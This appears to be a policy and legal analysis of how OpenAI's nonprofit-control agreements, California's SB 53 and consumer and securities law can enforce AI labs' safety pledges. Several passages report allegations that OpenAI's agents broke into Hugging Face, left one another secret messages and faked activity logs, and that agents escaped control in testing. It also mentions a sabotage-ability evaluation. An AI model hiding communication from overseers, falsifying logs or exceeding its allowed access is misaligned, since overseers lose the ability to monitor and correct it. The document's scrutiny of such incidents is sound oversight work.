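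The memorandum lets the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, demand precautions "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It does not specify when the committee must use this power. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

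On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", but the memorandum does not define a safety issue. If managers want to release a model in March and testers want until May, directors could treat the release date as a commercial question. They could also argue that revenue serves the mission, because a company that falls behind cannot influence how others build AI. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause.

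OpenAI must also tell Bonta's office about certain changes before it makes them.

| Commitment | How OpenAI could change it |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit controls the company | The nonprofit's board can give up its special shares, but it must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control |
| The company has the same mission as the nonprofit | The nonprofit must approve the change and give 21 days' notice |
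| The safety committee can halt releases | The nonprofit must give advance notice of any material change, with no minimum period |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | No notice rule specific to this commitment, though removing it would probably breach the memorandum |
| Headquarters stay in California | The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a move |

The 21 days give the attorney general time to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and to go to court if necessary, but no veto.

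### Enforcement and successors

Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the California memorandum, so customers, staff and rival companies probably cannot enforce it. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines, so the state would most likely ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. The nonprofit could assert its rights against the company, but nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

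The memorandum's main advantage over a safety framework is that neither side can end it without the other's written consent. It has no separate procedure for amendments, so they presumably need both sides' written consent too. But a friendly attorney general could agree to weaken it without asking a court or the public.

The memorandum does not expressly bind Bonta's successors. But it describes him as acting "on behalf of the People of the State of California", and one clause leaves a decision to the attorney general at "his/her" discretion, which suggests that the drafters expected the memorandum to outlast him. A successor would therefore probably inherit both the right to enforce it and the promise not to object. A successor with other priorities could also leave it unenforced, and outsiders could do little about it.

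Jennings's announcement lists OpenAI's commitments, including advance notice of significant changes in governance, but mentions no court, penalty or procedure for amending them. Her office's authority over Delaware charities does not depend on the statement, so a later attorney general could still sue if the nonprofit's directors neglected its mission.

On paper, OpenAI gave more than it received. Bonta promised not to object, provided that OpenAI had supplied accurate information, omitted no material facts and undergone no material change. The memorandum's last paragraph "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". Unlike the thrifts in *Winstar*, OpenAI has no obvious claim to damages if the state later decides to object.

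In practice, OpenAI's gains from the bargain were quite secure, because a court would be far more reluctant to undo a restructuring after investors had put in billions than to block one beforehand. The attorneys general were in a weaker position, because they had the most leverage before they consented and OpenAI's duties came afterwards. A written agreement that names a court reduces this problem, but somebody still has to notice a breach and be willing to sue.

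### The critics and the first year

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported similar doubts, with a headline citing critics who found the deal "full of holes".

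According to Not For Private Gain, Bonta replied that his office would be "keeping a close eye on OpenAI", and Jennings replied that hers was "not shy to go into the courtroom". In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta also argued that the concessions ensured that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose. The memorandum helps his office monitor OpenAI by requiring senior managers to be available to meet with it every quarter and members of a nonprofit committee to be available twice a year. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

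A year later, critics of the deal graded OpenAI's compliance in *OpenAI Report Card* and accepted that it had met the minimum requirements for the board. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have one director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. California's wording, unlike Delaware's, leaves slight doubt about whether this was enough, because it refers to "one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit). If "current" meant current in October 2025, an existing director should have left the company's board instead.

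Some of the report card's other criticisms go beyond the memorandum's text. According to the report card, the nonprofit must staff and resource its safety committee properly, but the memorandum contains no such duty. It does require the company to give the nonprofit whatever staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. The report card also criticizes OpenAI for removing "safety" from its mission statement, but the memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not every version OpenAI publishes. These gaps support the critics' broader complaint that the agreement is vague. A handful of part-time directors may also be unable to supervise a company of OpenAI's size, as Not For Private Gain warned in November 2025, and that would not breach the memorandum.

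There seems to be no public record of the committee using its power to halt a release, including during OpenAI's training pauses in 2026. It may have influenced those pauses privately. The public record would look much the same whether the power works mainly as a threat or nobody intends to use it.

### California's lawsuit

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led both states to investigate. California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported in November that Delaware had also served a subpoena, a year after approving the restructuring.

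On 16 November Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

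The state filed in the San Francisco court named in the memorandum, but the complaint's first page cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the law on charities. Bonta was free to do this because the memorandum does not affect either side's rights in other litigation. These laws may also suit him better, since he is asking for civil penalties, which the memorandum does not provide. The memorandum also did not require the safety committee to demand safer tests, although the committee oversees development as well as releases and could have done so.

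The state's argument also matters for other voluntary pledges. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that the company tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. If a court agrees, a company could face penalties for claiming to take precautions that it did not take, even if no law required them. A company could still drop a pledge openly, because it would not be misleading the public.

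The lawsuit supports the officials' claim that they would go to court. It also suggests that regular meetings were not enough to keep the state informed. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. The memorandum requires OpenAI to provide "timely information" about its operations for the meetings but does not mention safety incidents. An agreement that listed what OpenAI had to report, and how quickly, would have been easier to enforce. Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If he can prove that the directors did this, they may also have broken the rule about considering only the mission.

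### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, tried to enforce its founding promises himself. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his donations in its early years at $38 million, while The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts them at about $44 million. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in federal court in California. He argued that they had taken money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business. By the trial, his two main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had unfairly profited from his gifts.

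Members of the public usually lack standing to enforce a charity's purposes, which is why the attorneys general matter. Musk had a more direct interest as a donor, and his claims went to a three-week trial in spring 2026. On 18 May a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Michigan Public (2026)).

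Fortune (2026) reported that the limitation period was three years. The cutoff was therefore August 2021, three years before the federal suit and well after OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm. Musk argued that the period should start only when he discovered the misconduct, but no juror agreed. A limitation period is a problem for anyone relying on a broad promise that an organization abandons gradually, because a donor may run out of time while waiting for enough evidence to sue.

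The jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted badly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult.

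Musk was also an awkward representative of the public interest, because he had founded xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI, in 2023. Weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked the same two attorneys general to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). An attorney general has no competing company to benefit, but has many other cases and may be slower to act.

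Still, the lawsuit brought out information that the agreements had not. Documents from the case drew attention to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and the board member Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. A coalition called EyesOnOpenAI then asked Bonta to investigate the contract and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported. If OpenAI withheld material facts in 2025, it failed to meet a condition of Bonta's promise not to object. He could then challenge the restructuring, or use that threat to negotiate stricter terms.

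## California's law on published safety frameworks

OpenAI's agreement with Rob Bonta binds only OpenAI, but since January 2026 a California law known as SB 53 has required every large developer of the most advanced AI models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The companies still write their own promises, but the state can now fine a company that breaks them.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes its strictest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and whose revenue, including affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller companies that train such models have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

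The framework must deal with catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

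The company must describe its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company can comply while committing to very little.

However, the company must "implement" and "comply with" whatever framework it writes, and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, which nobody has to approve.

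SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their framework. It does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception applies only to statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework may escape a penalty for saying it complied, but it has still failed to comply.

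The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law does not define what counts as one violation, so a company that went three months without a required safeguard might have committed one or many. In the earlier example, a lab broke its pledge because pausing would have cost $200 million, while breaking it had an expected cost of $150 million. If the state also had a 50% chance of catching the lab, one maximum fine would add only $0.5 million to that expected cost. The attorney general would need to prove more than 100 violations for fines alone to make the lab keep its pledge.

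The law may achieve more by protecting employees who report violations. If an employee's job includes managing the risk of critical incidents, the company may not punish them for reporting a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This list of recipients does not include outside evaluators such as METR, which was at the centre of OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed.

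### Weakening a promise and ignoring it

Suppose a company's framework promises four weeks of outside testing before each release. A competitor is about to launch a similar model, and managers want to cut the testing to one week. They have several options:

- They change the promise to "outside testing where practicable" and publish the new text within 30 days, explaining that competition leaves less time. This is lawful.
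- They make the same change but never publish a justification. This breaks the rule on changes.
- They leave the text alone and release the model after one week. This breaks the duty to comply.
- They release it after one week and announce that they followed the framework. This probably adds a second violation.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and published its reasons. SB 53 would have allowed this even if the promise had been part of the safety framework the law requires. Model Republic describes the reversal as a kind of failure that current laws cannot address.

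The duty to justify changes is still useful. Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions left out most of the changes that mattered, and a large developer that omits a material change now risks a fine. But because the law allows 30 days to publish a revision, a company could revise its framework on the day it releases a model and publish the new version a month later. Until then, outsiders would judge the release against a framework the company had already replaced.

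### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused the company of not putting the required safeguards against misalignment in place. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work.

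The disputed rule covers OpenAI's internal use of the model. A table in OpenAI's 2025 framework lists the safeguards needed for a model with High hacking ability. For "large-scale internal deployment", it requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", with no exception for models of limited autonomy. In the neighbouring column, on risks, OpenAI warns that a model able to get round its monitoring could be dangerous "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which is roughly the ability to carry out a task such as a whole cyberattack without human direction.

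OpenAI's defence rests on that phrase. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy.

The framework's text supports the Midas Project's reading, because the entry in the column of requirements is unconditional. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said of the wording, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI's reading has some basis, since the framework gives autonomy as part of the reason for the safeguard. But OpenAI announced this reading only when it released the model, and a rule gives outsiders little protection if the company that wrote it can reinterpret it on the day it applies.

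OpenAI's reading also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust test for this, and it relied on substitute tests and expert judgment. Some evidence in its own system card suggests that the model may have such autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours. Apollo Research scored its ability to sabotage AI research at 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do, which is the kind of argument OpenAI was making. However, Apollo used short tasks and told the model to commit sabotage, and finding bugs for many hours is easier than running an entire attack alone.

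OpenAI could also argue that the rule never applied, since it treated the model as High only because it could not rule that level out. But it had written that it was "activating the associated safeguards", so this defence would raise the question of whether that statement was misleading. In the same document, OpenAI disclosed that it checked internal use only after it had happened, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. That disclosure would help OpenAI show good faith but would not excuse a failure to comply.

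The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice said only that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law. It does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since, so no court has decided whether a company can rely on ambiguity in its own framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 doesn't require them to interpret safety frameworks that way.

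### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

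OpenAI's agents may have come close to the fourth kind when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Mission Local, METR reported that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. This happened during a hacking test, but, as KQED put it, the models "were not told to leave the building". The state could therefore argue that OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. It would also have to show the increase in catastrophic risk.

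Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, after OpenAI's leaders opposed it. Since the attack, those leaders have called for strengthening SB 53.

The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but the first page of Bonta's November complaint against the company does not cite SB 53. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified. That may be true of the escapes, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI's assurances were misleading.

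The unfair competition law, which he did cite, may be more expensive to break. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, under this law and a related advertising law.

### Separate documents for legal compliance

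OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a second, separate framework to satisfy the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is now its official framework under SB 53 and also covers the European code of practice. It came out on 28 May 2026, so the Preparedness Framework appears to have been the binding one under SB 53 in February.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
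|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Manipulation of people | Not tracked | Covered, but without defined risk tiers |
| A model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking | High: requires security controls and safeguards against misuse and misalignment | Tier 2: no specific safeguards |
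| A model that can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3: no specific safeguards |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, on conditions | No such clause |

The legal document covers more kinds of harm but commits OpenAI to less. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI decides what is appropriate and acceptable. The document sets few fixed requirements, so there is little need for a clause about lowering them in response to competitors. If it had been the binding text in February, the Midas Project would have had little basis for a complaint.

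Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. Model Republic, which campaigns for stricter rules, describes the framework as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The gap has probably narrowed, because Anthropic loosened the voluntary policy in February 2026.

Legal force seems to have made both companies more cautious about what they put in the binding document. A lawyer who knows that any specific sentence could lead to a penalty will prefer "appropriate" to a number. The fine can't explain much of this caution, since a 10% chance of one maximum penalty costs only $100,000 on average. Companies probably worry more about an investigation, the publicity, and how other plaintiffs could use an official finding.

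There are also more innocent explanations. A legal document has to use the law's definitions, and a company may want to revise its research policy without going through a legal procedure each time. Both companies kept their voluntary policies, and OpenAI wrote in May that its policy included practices beyond the legal requirements. The evidence suggests that SB 53 has made few of the companies' stricter promises enforceable, but it does not show that the law reduced what they promise overall.

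Bonta could argue that the voluntary policies are binding too. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI would reply that the law requires one framework and that it has said which one that is. OpenAI probably has the better argument, but the law also bans any misleading statement a company makes about managing catastrophic risk, so a company that secretly ignored a strict voluntary policy could still face a penalty.

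Model Republic calls for both minimum standards and independent checks. It argues that checks alone would achieve little, since an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its undemanding compliance document. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's open-endedness may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical rules. Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark have proposed a system that would meet both concerns, in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to develop the technical methods. No such bodies exist yet, and they might compete for clients by being lenient.

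### Deception and securities law

Two older federal laws can also apply to voluntary pledges. One is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the FTC used against Rytr. A company can violate it by breaking a promise that matters to consumers. The hotel company Wyndham told customers that it made commercially reasonable efforts to protect their data. Hackers broke in three times in 2008 and 2009, and the FTC alleged that Wyndham's security had been far worse than promised. In 2014 a federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss the deception claim. The parties settled the following year, so no court decided whether Wyndham had deceived anyone.

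An AI company that advertises secure testing but does not provide it could face a similar claim. A promise to pause before a catastrophe is harder to bring under this law, because the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to people choosing a chatbot. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks that order. It did this with Facebook, which agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of an earlier privacy order.

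Investors can sue over false statements that affect a company's value, but courts usually reject suits over statements of vague ideals. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had violated the company's code of conduct. Shareholders argued that the company had misled them by promoting the code. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit ruled against them because it considered such a code aspirational, not a guarantee that everyone would obey it.

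Concrete claims about safety are riskier. Massey Energy, a coal company, had told investors that its accident rates were better than the industry's. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people, and investors alleged that the figures were false. In 2012 a federal judge in West Virginia let their case go ahead. An AI company would therefore probably be safe saying "We take safety seriously", but it would not be safe saying "outside experts tested this model for four weeks" if the tests had never happened.

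Anthropic said in its 2026 prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which is a fairly concrete statement, though partly a matter of judgment. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about another company's share offering, the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue merely because a sincere opinion turns out to be wrong, but they can sue if the opinion was misleading because the company left out facts about its basis. Such a claim is harder to make against Anthropic because it disclosed the basis for its conclusion.

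If Anthropic weakened its safety policy after selling shares, it would mainly have to avoid misleading investors about the change.

### New York and the threat of federal preemption

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states without a comprehensive federal law in place, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which is due to take effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Its penalties are somewhat higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours.

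Congress could override both laws. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with a federal agency. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. Model Republic notes that the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification to replace them.

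Congress had not acted by mid-November. Barmann reported that a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still pending. The effect of any federal law will depend on what replaces the state rules. If Congress adopted the White House's March proposal as written, a company that ignored its own framework would no longer face a penalty under SB 53, though it could still be liable for misleading consumers or investors.
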